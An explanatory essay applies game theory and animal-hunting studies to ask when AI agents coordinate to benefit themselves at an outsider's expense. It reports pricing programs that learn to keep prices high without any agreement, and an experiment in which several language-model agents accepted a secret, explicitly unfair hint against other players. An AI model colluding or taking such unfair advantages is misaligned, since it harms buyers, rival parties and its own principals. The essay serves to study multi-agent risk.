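# When AI agents coordinate against a third party who is not in the game

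## What it means to coordinate against someone outside the game

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that raises the agents' own rewards and leaves someone else worse off. An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal without a person approving each step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three ways in which groups of such agents can fail. The others are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to reach it together, and conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. The party harmed by collusion has no part in the agents' interaction, and may be a buyer, an investor, a regulator, or the agents' own principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for.

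The vocabulary for analysing such cases comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide too.

### Players, payoffs and the prosecutor

A game consists of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function. Player *i*'s payoff function, *r*ᵢ, assigns a number to every combination of actions in *A*, the set of all possible combinations. For AI agents, the payoff functions together form the reward structure. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action.

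The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND, an American research organisation. In the version that Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff tell for Econlib, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. If only one confesses, that suspect is treated leniently as a state's witness and the other gets an especially harsh sentence. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

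In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosecutor gains when both prisoners confess, though most retellings cover only the prisoners' misfortune. Convictions would have been harder to get if the prisoners had cooperated with each other by staying silent. The prosecutor's offer of leniency shaped the payoffs, but the prosecutor doesn't appear in the payoff table. Competition authorities give companies the same choice. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 for coordinating prices, MAN received full immunity for revealing the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros, as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recount in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*.

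### The stag and the buyers

A second standard game, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts. Either can instead leave and catch a hare alone, which is worth less than half a stag, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase hares, because in each case neither hunter gains by switching alone. A hunter's only reason to leave the stag hunt is doubt that the other will stay. Accounts of the game treat the joint hunt as the good outcome and leave out the stag's payoff.

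A price cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep prices up, has the same structure, with customers in place of the stag. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of two firms that sell an identical good costing $1 to make. Each firm can charge $4 or $2, and if their prices differ, all customers go to the cheaper one. The last column below follows from the same figures.

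| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | What buyers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $4 | $90 | $90 | 60 units at $4 |
| A charges $2, B charges $4 | $72 | $0 | 72 units at $2 |
| Both charge $2 | $36 | $36 | 72 units at $2 |

The firms' profits are ranked as in a stag hunt. A firm that undercuts its partner earns $72 instead of $90, so the high price holds once both firms expect it. Buyers then pay $120 more in total for the 60 units they still buy, and they buy 12 fewer units. They lose more than the $108 the two firms gain together, which Dixit and Nalebuff describe as the general rule for collusion on prices.

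Adding a third firm turns the cartel into a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the three firms earns $60 at the high price, but a firm that undercuts the other two earns $72, so every firm now prefers to undercut. The firms regard this as a failure to cooperate, but CORE Econ points out that the result may still be the better one, because the game leaves out consumers' payoffs.

An outsider is someone whose welfare depends on what the players do, but who has no move in their game and whose losses no player is penalised for. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) represent this with one additional function, *w*, which gives the third party's welfare for every combination of actions in *A*. They call it collusion when the players keep their payoffs above the Nash level and the third party's welfare falls below its level at the Nash equilibrium.

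### What repetition adds

Sellers usually compete with each other more than once. In a repeated game, the same players choose again in every round, and a strategy is a rule that can base the next action on everything that has happened so far. Players usually care less about later rounds, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.8, which makes a dollar in the next round worth 80 cents now and a dollar in the round after that worth 64 cents.

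Repetition by itself does not raise prices. Harrington takes two firms in a prisoner's dilemma over prices and shows that if their strategies ignore the past, the only equilibrium is a low price in every round. To keep prices high, the firms need strategies under which a rival's price cut today leads to low prices tomorrow. Dixit and Nalebuff give an example with two soft-drink makers. Each earns $10 million a month if both charge a high price and $9 million if both charge a low one, while a firm that undercuts the other earns $12 million that month. Undercutting therefore gains $2 million at once, and each month of retaliation costs the cheater $1 million, so a threat of more than two months' retaliation will deter a firm that is patient enough.

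### Cooperation or collusion

This mechanism works the same way whether its result is good or bad. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, compares fishing fleets that limit their catch with oil producers that limit their output. Both groups have the same incentive to cheat and the same difficulty holding their agreement together. People praise the fishing agreement because it leaves fish for later generations, and condemn the oil agreement because it raises fuel prices for drivers. The fishing agreement also affects outsiders, since a smaller catch normally raises the price of fish that year.

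Societies distinguish these cases by who is harmed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) lists kinds of cooperation that productive societies forbid: students sharing answers in an exam, peer reviewers asking authors for payment in return for a favourable review, and firms coordinating their prices. Each can benefit the participants. Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesize that broad gains in the ability to cooperate will do more good than harm, partly because cooperation is certain to benefit those who cooperate, while harm to those left out is a side effect that may not arise. This hypothesis is about the average, so buyers in a particular market could still be harmed.

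Researchers agree on the examples more than on the word. On one view collusion is a breach of rules. Idowu and colleagues describe it as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms by which several actors gain an advantage at the expense of others. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) has a stricter version, in which the agents must also coordinate in secret. The rival view is that collusion is simply cooperation that somebody does not want. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", and they have reasons for the breadth. It is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm, the law may not yet forbid what such programs do, and programs can pass information in ways that look nothing like human communication. (Idowu and colleagues in fact use both definitions, opening their article with the second.)

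Each definition has a weakness. A definition based on rules misses any harm that no rule covers, and the gaps in the rules are large. For example, CentroCompetencia notes that sellers who watch and match one another's prices without an agreement break neither European nor American competition law. A definition based on what is unwanted leaves unclear whose objections count, since a cartel's shareholders don't share its buyers' objections.

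Some economists define collusion by its mechanism rather than by rules or approval. For Harrington, collusion is a scheme that rewards a rival for keeping prices up and punishes it for cutting them, and high prices are only the result. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, denies that a published example of high prices without threats is collusion, since one seller in it behaves competitively and the other does not. Hartline acknowledges that the buyer pays the high price either way, and concludes that regulators would have to act against sellers who price naively as well as those who manipulate the market, and may struggle to tell them apart.

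Collusion can also be defined by its results alone. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) adopts a definition from *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), under which a group colludes when a change in its strategies makes every member better off and everyone else worse off. The great advantage of this definition is that an observer can measure collusion without guessing at intentions. Taken literally, however, it also covers two firms that jointly develop a better product and ruin a third. The definition works better if it also requires that the agents coordinated, and if the loss falls on an outsider rather than a competitor. Collusion is then coordination that benefits a coalition at an outsider's expense, where a coalition is two or more agents that each get more by acting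 together than by acting only for themselves against the others. The coordination may be explicit (agreed in words) or tacit. Secrecy and broken rules remain useful evidence, but agents can collude without either.

### Outsiders who answer back

The stag can do nothing to the hunters once they have killed it. Other outsiders do respond, but usually late. Buyers, for example, buy less when the price rises, and sales in the two-firm market fall from 72 units to 60. The firms' profit figures already include this drop, and the high price still earns them more.

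A regulator can do more, but takes longer. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) describes a process in which an authority or an injured party detects a suspicious pattern, decides whether to prosecute, persuades a court to hear the case, and only then obtains the internal documents that might prove collusion. The authority may settle along the way, and if it cannot prosecute, it can still try to bring new competitors into the market. In practice, American courts look for evidence that the firms communicated. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a plaintiff who can show only parallel conduct cannot get far enough in the case to obtain the internal documents.

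A fine deters an AI agent only if it enters the agent's reward. A program that learns from each week's profit learns nothing from a penalty that its owner pays years later, so the regulator has no influence on how that program behaves. If the owner builds the expected fine into the reward, the outsider's loss begins to affect the program's choices.

### How the agents come to act

Two kinds of AI agent matter here. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that earned reward. In Harrington's illustration, two booksellers independently install programs that experiment with pricing rules in search of higher profit. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits both rise and stay high. Neither manager knows that the other has installed such a program, and neither understands what the programs have learned. Harrington argues that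 American law does not cover this case because it requires an agreement.

The second kind is the language-model agent, a large language model that receives a goal and tools and acts over many steps. It need not learn anything during the game. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, each agent reads the rules and its own observations as text, then writes out an action and a reason for it. Its goal depends partly on wording, so its payoffs are harder to specify than a trading program's. The experimenters offered agents a secret strategic hint that they described as unfair to the other players. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted every time when instructed to maximise survival and points, and 14% of the time without those instructions. Nine of the twelve models tested accepted at exactly the same rate either way. The stated reward therefore matters a good deal for some models, while dispositions from training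 seem to determine what others do.

### The questions to ask

Someone who has to judge whether a given group of agents will combine against an outsider can take four questions in order.

1. Does acting together pay? Compare what each agent earns when all coordinate with what it earns when each acts only for itself. If the first figure is no higher, there is no reason to expect a coalition.

2. Does the group hold? A joint gain is not enough if a member can do better still by leaving, or by letting the others carry the cost. Two firms in the textbook market could hold their price and three could not, although all three would have gained.

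3. Is it coordination at all? In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook, an episode that Hammond and colleagues mention as an amusing and harmless one. The price was far above any competitive level, but the programs were not working together.

4. Who bears the loss? Compare the outsider's welfare with what it would have been had each agent acted for itself. If nobody outside the group is worse off, the agents have only cooperated. If somebody is, it matters whether that person can respond, and whether the response will reach the agents' rewards in time to change what they do.

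## Does acting together pay? Evidence from chimpanzee hunts

Zoologists have measured the gains from joint action for decades, because many predators hunt both alone and in groups. In a group hunt, the predators are the players and the prey is the outsider, since no hunter loses anything when the prey dies. Chimpanzees make a good test case because their communities split into small parties that change through the day, so the same male can hunt alone on one occasion and with four others on the next. They also get most of their food from plants, so they can pass up a hunt that isn't worth the effort.

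### Four ways to hunt

In 1988 the ecologists Craig Packer and Lore Ruttan published a game-theoretic model of when predators should hunt together. Each animal in the model follows one of four strategies:

- A cooperator attacks prey whether it is alone or has a companion.
- A cheater attacks if it finds the prey first, but leaves the kill to its companion if the companion got there first.
- A scavenger never hunts and waits for another animal to make a kill.
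- A solitary avoids the others and always hunts alone.

Packer and Ruttan looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly every animal follows it, an animal that does something else fares worse.

They found that whether cooperative hunting is stable depends on the prey. When the prey is one large animal that a single predator can rarely bring down, cooperation is stable only if lone hunters do much worse than groups. The group's extra success has to make up for dividing the meat and for what cheaters and scavengers eat. Cheating and scavenging become more common as groups grow, because only some of the group are needed for a kill and the rest can eat without taking part.

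If the prey is one small animal that its captor can keep, cooperation is almost never stable, because the whole group is competing for one meal. Cheaters and scavengers get nothing either. Hunting alone is best unless a lone hunter hardly ever finds or catches anything. (Packer and Ruttan allow an exception for predators that must live in groups for some other reason, and so have to share.)

When predators attack a herd or a shoal, each can make its own kill, so a hunter doesn't lose meat by having companions. Cooperation is then stable as long as it makes hunting even slightly more efficient. A cheater gives up the chance to catch its own prey, so cheating works well only when hunting is very demanding.

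Packer and Ruttan compared these predictions with documented cases of cooperative hunting. Groups often killed several prey at once, but hunters of multiple prey did clearly better together than alone in very few cases. Packer and Ruttan concluded that such animals probably hunt together because they already live together. A group's success rate is also a poor measure of each member's gain. MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012) point out in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk* that, across predators, the success rate tends to rise with the first few hunters and then level off.

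The prediction about large prey has held up better. *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting* (Creel, Goodheart and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and describes heavier prey as one of the most consistent benefits of hunting in groups. Lions on the Serengeti show why weight matters. Groups made a kill in 82 of 273 hunts and lone lions in 37 of 249, so groups succeeded about twice as often. Two lions that split an ordinary kill would therefore only break even, and three would each get less than by hunting alone. Larger groups, however, can kill buffalo, which small groups do not.

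The gain can also disappear when the prey changes. In Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve in the 1990s, African wild dogs in packs of nine or more adults mostly killed wildebeest (about 93 kilograms each), while smaller packs mostly killed impala (about 32 kilograms). Creel and colleagues studied two ecosystems in Zambia where poachers have reduced the numbers of large prey. Across 346 kills, large packs did not take heavier animals than small packs did, and they moved further and worked harder when they hunted.

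### The joining condition

A single inequality describes the choice each hunter faces. Let *P*ₙ be the chance that a group of *n* hunters makes a kill, *V*ₙ the value of what it kills, *s* the number of animals that share the meat, and *C*ₙ the cost of the hunt to each hunter. Hunting together pays if

*P*ₙ × *V*ₙ ÷ *s* − *C*ₙ > *P*₁ × *V*₁ − *C*₁

The right-hand side is the payoff of a lone hunter who eats the whole catch.

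This condition is harder to meet than it looks. In *The meat-scrap hypothesis*, Tennie, Gilby and Mundry (2008) start from a baseline in which each hunter catches something with probability *p*, whatever the others do. A group fails only if every member fails, so a group of *n* hunters succeeds with probability *P*ₙ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They set *p* at 0.32, the success rate of a lone hunter at Gombe National Park in Tanzania. The table uses their formula and assumes equal shares and no bystanders.

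| Hunters | Chance that the group makes a kill | Expected share per hunter, in kills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

A larger group kills more often, but each hunter eats less on average, whatever the value of *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* hunters succeeds is at most *n* × *p*, so if they split the catch equally, each can expect at most *p* of a catch.

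Joining therefore benefits a hunter only if hunters make one another more effective. Tennie and colleagues calculate that if the only improvement is in the amount of meat, five hunters must take 1.87 times as much per kill as one hunter, and ten must take 3.27 times as much. If the only improvement is in each hunter's chance of a catch, that chance must rise from 32% to 66% in a group of three. In a group of four, even a certain kill would leave each hunter with a quarter of a monkey, less than the 0.32 a lone hunter gets on average. If the only improvement is in effort, and a lone hunt takes effort equal to a quarter of a kill's value, each member of a group of five must use 60% less effort, and each member of a group of ten 89% less.

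In 1994, Christophe Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, proposed two conditions for cooperative hunting. First, the success rate must be low for lone hunters and rise as others join, so that a hunter gains more in a group than alone. Second, something must limit how much meat goes to animals that did not hunt. Without that limit, a chimpanzee already on the scene does best to watch, even if group hunters gain more than lone ones.

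### Tall trees and short trees

Boesch's conditions imply that chimpanzees should hunt differently in different places. In *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees*, Boesch (2002) compared records from Taï with those from two Tanzanian parks, Gombe and Mahale. The last column counts group hunts in which chimpanzees took complementary roles, such as driving the monkeys or lying in ambush.

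| Site | Solitary hunts | Group hunts | Share of hunts in groups | Group hunts with complementary roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taï | 52 | 274 | 84% | 211 (77%) |
| Gombe | 55 | 31 | 36% | 6 (19%) |
| Mahale | 14 | 37 | 72% | 0 |

Boesch attributes the contrast between Taï and Gombe to the trees. The usual prey is the red colobus monkey. A chimpanzee weighs four or five times as much as an adult colobus, so the monkey can sit on branches too thin to hold a chimpanzee. At Taï the colobus live in trees more than 40 metres high, and the continuous canopy gives them escape routes in every direction. At Gombe the trees are only about 15 metres high and the canopy has gaps, so a single chimpanzee can corner a monkey. Lone hunters at Gombe catch colobus more than five times as quickly as lone hunters at Taï.

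Boesch found that hunters at Taï got the most meat when three to five of them worked together. *Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees*, by Boesch, Boesch and Vigilant, reports that hunters in groups of that size also did better than bystanders and latecomers. At Gombe, bystanders did as well as hunters, and did better when five chimpanzees hunted. In Packer and Ruttan's terms, a colobus is small prey that one chimpanzee can keep, so solitary hunting should win, as it does at Gombe, unless lone hunters are very inefficient, as they are at Taï.

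Chimpanzees at Taï cooperate more when they hunt than those at Gombe, but both succeed in 52% of hunts overall. Taï chimpanzees catch heavier monkeys, yet Gombe chimpanzees get more meat per minute of hunting. For a chimpanzee at Taï, however, the relevant comparison is with hunting alone there, and lone hunters at Taï do badly.

Kinship is a rival explanation, because an animal that feeds its relatives helps spread its own genes. Boesch and colleagues tested this with DNA. The average relatedness of males was close to zero at both sites, so it cannot explain why the Taï males hunt together so much more. Individual Taï males tended to hunt with males of similar rank, and did not hunt more often with their closer relatives.

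The canopy does not explain everything, however. Mahale chimpanzees mostly hunted in groups but never took complementary roles. Some of the Mahale records may describe a different kind of hunting. In *My studies of primates*, Takahata recalls that hunts there were sporadic between 1979 and 1981, when the prey were young ungulates or red-tailed monkeys, and that the chimpanzees specialised in red colobus only later. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees hunted only in groups and succeeded 82% of the time, again with little collaboration. Tennie and colleagues suggest that the very large Ngogo parties simply overwhelm the monkeys.

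### Lone hunters at Gombe

In the early 1970s many scientists thought that chimpanzees hunted monkeys only by acting together. Geza Teleki, who wrote the first comprehensive study of hunting at Gombe, reported that by August 1970 nobody had seen a lone chimpanzee chase, catch and eat an animal. In a 1978 article, *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?*, Busse analysed 64 hunts that the Gombe researchers had recorded in 1973 and 1974. In 19 of them an adult male hunted alone, and six of those hunts ended in a kill.

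Lone hunters succeeded 32% of the time and groups 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it was real, it was too small to make joining worthwhile for the meat. Two hunters who shared equally at the average group rate could expect 0.28 of a kill each, less than the 0.32 each could expect alone. This calculation is rough, because on five occasions the chimpanzees killed more than one monkey. An individual's own chance of making a kill fell as the group grew.

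The successful hunters behaved as if having other chimpanzees nearby were a disadvantage. Ten of them fled with the carcass at once. Two lone males who each ate a whole monkey stayed silent and did not try to attract others. An old, low-ranking male called Mike seized the kill at all five hunts he attended.

According to Boesch, lone hunters at Gombe succeed in about half of their attempts, a higher rate than Busse gives. If that figure is right, the case for joining a hunt is even weaker.

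Gombe chimpanzees nevertheless hunted in groups about a third of the time. To find out why, Tennie and colleagues analysed 411 hunts there between 1976 and 2001. The amount of meat per hunter did not change with the number of hunters, but a male's odds of eating any meat rose by 18% with each additional hunter.

They propose that a chimpanzee needs only a scrap of meat from a hunt. Meat supplies nutrients such as vitamin B12, which plants almost entirely lack, and a small piece may be enough. In that case, hunters can share a carcass without reducing one another's benefit, as long as there is enough for each of them to get a scrap. Suppose a carcass can satisfy six chimpanzees and each hunter's chance of a catch is again 0.32. By their formula, each member of a group of six has a 90% chance of getting what he needs, compared with 32% alone, and even in a group of 18 he does better than he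 would alone. The figure of six is arbitrary, and researchers do not know how much meat a chimpanzee requires. If this explanation is right, though, the benefit of joining a coalition depends on how its members value their shares as well as on how much they catch. AI agents on a team are in the same position as these chimpanzees if each agent receives the full reward whenever the team succeeds. Any increase in the team's chance of success is then a reason to join, unless the drawbacks of joining outweigh the gain.

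At Kanyawara, another site in Uganda, a male was also more likely to get meat when more chimpanzees hunted, according to *Economic profitability of social predation among wild chimpanzees* (2008). But in the largest parties, non-hunters were just as likely as hunters to get meat, which gave males a reason not to join the hunt.

### Who ate at Taï

Boesch found that hunters at Taï got more meat than bystanders, but perhaps only because the chimpanzees who most wanted meat both hunted and begged harder. In *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018) returned to the question with two other Taï groups, more than 20 years after the earlier observations. Over two field seasons between October 2013 and May 2015, they recorded 143 monkey hunts, 80 of them successful. They counted a chimpanzee as a hunter if it approached or chased the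 monkeys in the canopy at any point, and as a bystander if it stayed out of the whole hunt. Hunts had an average of 3.08 hunters and 2.58 bystanders.

Lone hunters succeeded in 16% of their hunts and groups in 61%. The chance of a kill rose with the number of hunters even after Samuni and colleagues controlled for the size of the party, the availability of fruit and whether the canopy was wet. It was also higher when the chimpanzees had first patrolled for monkeys together, moving slowly and quietly and rarely stopping to feed. They made a kill on about 85% of hunting days with a patrol and 47% without. The observations cannot show whether patrols raise the motivation to hunt or motivated chimpanzees go on patrol.

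A success rate of 61% against 16% looks like an overwhelming case for joining. Per hunter, it is much closer. Lone hunters account for 14% of the hunts, so for the overall mean to be 3.08, group hunts must have averaged about 3.4 hunters:

0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 3.42 ≈ 3.08

Dividing 0.61 by 3.42 gives about 0.18 successful hunts per hunter, against 0.16 for a chimpanzee hunting alone. This comparison leaves out any costs and the shares that bystanders take. If the prey were the same size in both cases and lone hunters kept everything they caught, group hunters would have to keep about 90% of the meat to do better than lone hunters.

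The success rate for lone hunts is also uncertain because it rests on few kills. Lone hunts made up 14% of the 143 hunts, or about 20, and 16% of those succeeded, which is about three kills. One more kill would have raised the lone rate to about 20% and reversed the comparison.

Joining a hunt would still be worthwhile if groups caught heavier prey. Creel and colleagues cite Boesch's 1994 finding that the mass of the prey rose eightfold as hunting groups grew from one chimpanzee to seven. If a typical group at Taï catches monkeys only 50% heavier than a lone hunter's, the expected return per hunter rises from 0.18 to 0.27 of a lone hunter's kill. The case for joining at Taï therefore depends on the size of the catch at least as much as on the success rate.

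Chimpanzees also choose when to hunt alone, and they may do so under different circumstances than when they hunt in groups. Simulations avoid that problem because the experimenters set the payoffs. *The effects of social rank and payoff structure* (2022), a study of evolving digital animals, fixed the success rates of lone and group hunts and varied the rewards. Group hunting became more common when it offered each animal a larger reward relative to hunting alone.

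For 53 of the successful hunts, Samuni and colleagues knew which adults had hunted, which had begged and which had eaten. The chimpanzee who caught the monkey always ate. Among the others who begged, 97% of hunters and 70% of non-hunters received a share. Having hunted predicted access to meat better than anything else they measured. Older chimpanzees were also more likely to get meat, and more animals got a share when the monkey was an adult or when fruit was scarce. Rank and sex made no detectable difference.

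To check whether hunters were just more determined beggars, the researchers examined video of 149 bouts of begging at 24 kills. Hunters begged for 77 seconds on average and bystanders for 121, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hunters and bystanders each harassed the owner of the meat in 18% of bouts. Hunters did not have the advantage of arriving first, either. They were often in different trees, spread over about 50 metres, while the bystanders followed from the ground and often reached the carcass sooner.

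This is good evidence that Taï chimpanzees reward participation. It is weaker evidence that participation is worth the effort, because the comparison covers who got meat, not how much each animal ate. A bystander who begs has a 70% chance of getting some meat without hunting. The best evidence on amounts is still Boesch's earlier finding that hunters gained more than bystanders in groups of three to five.

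### When someone else takes the catch

Other chimpanzee populations divide meat by different rules. Boesch and colleagues report that at Gombe, rank best predicts how much meat a chimpanzee gets, whether by sharing or by stealing. At Mahale dominant males usually secure the carcass and favour their allies, and at Ngogo the owners of meat share with males who support them in other contexts. Taï is the only one of these four sites where the rules clearly favour those who hunted. Tennie and colleagues think the difficulty of the hunt explains this, because hunters who need active collaboration to make a kill have a reason to punish cheats by withholding meat.

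A troop of baboons near Gilgil in Kenya had no such protection. According to Boesch, who cites work by the primatologist Shirley Strum, the troop's main hunter was its highest-ranking male, and hunts were regular while he held that position. Baboons don't share meat intentionally, but the other hunters were content with the scraps they found on the ground. Then he lost his rank, and he stopped hunting because the new dominant male stole every catch he made. The others stopped too, and hunting soon disappeared from the troop. In the joining condition, theft cuts the hunter's share to zero without reducing the effort of hunting. The same is true for a lone hunter, so the baboons could not solve the problem by hunting separately.

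*Confessions of a baboon watcher* (Strum, 2023) gives a different account. Strum had recorded 100 episodes of predation in 1,000 hours of observation, which made these baboons the most predatory nonhuman primates then known. The males had learned to chase gazelles towards one another instead of in random directions, so they caught more. By early 1975 the hunting had stopped, perhaps because the male who started it had moved to another troop. Both accounts could be true, since a male who keeps losing his catches has little reason to stay. But if his departure was the cause, joint hunting ended even though the remaining males knew how to do it and had found that it worked.

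A joint gain may not be enough to start the behaviour either. *Cultural transmission, competition for prey, and the evolution of cooperative hunting* (Borofsky, Feldman and Ram, 2024) models predators that learn either to hunt small prey alone or to hunt big prey with a partner. Learning to cooperate benefits an animal only if its partner has learned it too. When cooperators are rare, cooperation therefore spreads only if they teach it to potential partners or if siblings interact. The Gilgil male seems to have met this obstacle when he changed troops. In an interview for Scientia Global's *Learning from baboons*, Strum said that the male did not take the hunting tradition with him.

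## Does the group hold? Free riding among lions, wolves and wild dogs

An animal that lives in a group can often eat without hunting. It follows the others, keeps clear of hooves and horns, and arrives once the prey is dead. Biologists call this free riding because the animal shares the food but not the effort or risk of catching it. The joining condition does not cover this case because it compares hunting in a group with hunting alone, whereas an animal already in a group can choose between hunting and watching.

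Let *c* be the extra cost of hunting instead of watching, *V* the value of a kill, and *s* the number of animals that share it equally. If *n* − 1 others are already hunting, one more animal should take part when

(*P*ₙ − *P*ₙ₋₁) × *V* ÷ *s* > *c*

This is the participation condition. The bracketed term is how much the animal's own effort raises the chance of a kill. The animal bears the full burden of that effort but gets only its share of the extra meat. If hunters get more meat than watchers, as at Taï, the animal has a further reason to hunt.

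Larger groups make the condition harder to meet, because more animals share the meat and each hunter usually adds less. If each hunter has a 32% chance of a catch, as lone chimpanzees did at Gombe, a second hunter raises the group's chance from 32% to 54%. With equal shares, the second hunter gains an extra 0.11 of a kill on average by joining in. A tenth hunter adds one percentage point and gains 0.001 of a kill, which even a slight risk of injury would outweigh.

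### Lions that stay behind

In *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, Scheel and Packer (1991) measured what each lion did in 64 communal hunts of four prey species and used a statistical model to sort the behaviour into three strategies. A refraining lion took no part in the hunt. A conforming lion hunted in a group whose members all behaved alike, and a pursuing lion hunted actively while its companions' behaviour varied.

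Lions refrained from hunting more often when the prey was warthog, which seemed easy to catch, and less often when it was zebra or buffalo. Scheel and Packer considered several explanations and concluded that the refraining lions were exploiting their companions. Males refrained more often than females and pursued prey less. But in Sridhar's interview *Revisiting Packer et al. 1990* (2021), Packer describes males as good providers who catch buffalo.

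A buffalo is also a much bigger meal than a warthog, so these results alone cannot separate the difficulty of the prey from its value. Packer offers a better comparison in the interview. Serengeti lions never cooperate to catch Thomson's gazelle, while lions at Etosha in Namibia hunt springbok together. The two antelopes are about the same size, but springbok at Etosha are very hard for a lone lion to catch. The Etosha evidence comes from a single group of females, so other features of that group could explain the difference.

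### Wolves and elk

Free riding is one possible reason hunting success levels off after the first few hunters. Another is interference, where hunters get in one another's way. MacNulty and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in Yellowstone National Park, where open grassland let them watch individual wolves. Their records cover 94 recognisable wolves and 469 encounters with elk between 1995 and 2003.

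They divided each hunt into three tasks: attacking the elk, selecting one, and killing it. Each additional wolf raised the odds of success by about 44%, up to a group of four for attacking and killing and three for selecting. Larger groups did no better. Individual wolves also became less likely to select or kill an elk at about the group size where the group's success levelled off.

MacNulty and colleagues estimated each wolf's ability from its age, sex and weight. They did not find that growing larger hurt the success of groups with many poor hunters most, as it should have if clumsy companions were the problem. Large groups also did not take detectably longer over any task, as they would if wolves were colliding or competing for space.

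Other results fitted free riding. As groups grew, individual participation fell fastest in killing, the most dangerous task, and slowest in attacking, the safest. In large groups, breeding wolves, which had pups to feed, kept attacking and killing more than non-breeders did. When attacking and selecting, wolves held back more if their companions were capable hunters who could probably succeed without them. Taking turns could not explain the decline, since a wolf that had already performed a task that day was more likely to perform it again.

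The evidence is weakest for killing. A statistical model in which group size had no effect on the group's killing success fitted the data almost as well as the best one. Poor companions may also have made wolves in large groups less likely to kill, though this effect was not statistically significant. The observers recorded whether a wolf completed a task, so they had to infer how hard it was trying. Still, interference would not readily explain why breeders behaved differently from non-breeders or why wolves held back among good hunters.

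The elk gained little from this free riding. A group of ten was about as dangerous as a group of four, because four willing hunters were enough. A price cartel is more fragile, since a single seller can break it by undercutting the others. Free riding protects an outsider more when the coalition needs more of its members to take part.

### Wolves and bison

Bison are larger and more aggressive than elk, and more likely to injure attacking wolves. *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison* (MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues, 2014) applied the same methods to 239 encounters between wolves and bison. A lone wolf captured a bison in about 1% of attempts, compared with 14% for elk. Capture success rose with group size up to about 11 wolves (plausible range 9 to 13) and may have kept rising beyond that.

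Each additional wolf raised the odds of capturing a bison by 40% up to that point. The table combines these odds with lone wolves' success rates to estimate roughly how much the last wolf to join contributes. The estimate ignores differences between packs.

| Wolves hunting | Chance of capturing an elk | Added by the last wolf | Chance of capturing a bison | Added by the last wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
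| 1 | 14% | 14 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 19% | 5 points | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 33% | 7 points | 2.7% | 0.8 points |
| 8 | 33% | 0 | 10% | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 33% | 0 | 23% | 5 points |

An eighth wolf does not improve a pack's chances in an elk hunt, so it has little reason to take part. In a bison hunt, an eighth wolf does improve the chances and an eleventh improves them more, but a second adds less than half a percentage point. A hard target therefore favours joint effort only if extra participants make a real difference, and the first few may not. Once enough members are taking part, adding more weakens the incentive to help and divides the reward among more animals.

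MacNulty and colleagues attribute the rising success with bison to greater cooperation. They had measured each wolf's effort with elk, but with bison they inferred cooperation from the groups' results. They counted an animal as captured once wolves had bitten and held it. Captured elk nearly always died, but captured bison often escaped, so killing a bison may take more wolves than capturing one.

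Prey that is harder to kill can thus keep more wolves contributing to a hunt, but there is little evidence that it leads to larger packs. The pack in Yellowstone's Pelican Valley, where bison were the main winter prey, averaged 10.6 wolves. Packs in northern Yellowstone that mainly hunted elk averaged 10.0, and packs in Canada's Wood Buffalo National Park that mainly hunted bison averaged 8.6. MacNulty and colleagues suspect that even large packs avoid bison when they can find safer prey, because the meat is not worth the time and the risk of injury.

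### The cost of the chase

For African wild dogs, the answer can depend heavily on what researchers measure. In the Selous Game Reserve, the ecologists Scott and Nancy Creel observed 905 hunts and 404 kills. Larger packs succeeded more often, took heavier prey, killed several animals at once more often and had shorter chases. But dogs in medium-sized packs got less food per day than dogs in either small or large packs, so a dog in a small pack could end up with less food if its pack grew to medium size.

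But running uses energy, so a dog that runs less needs less food. When the Creels divided the food by the distance the dogs covered in hunting, the return per dog rose with pack size. According to Creel and colleagues, each dog's net energy gain rose too.

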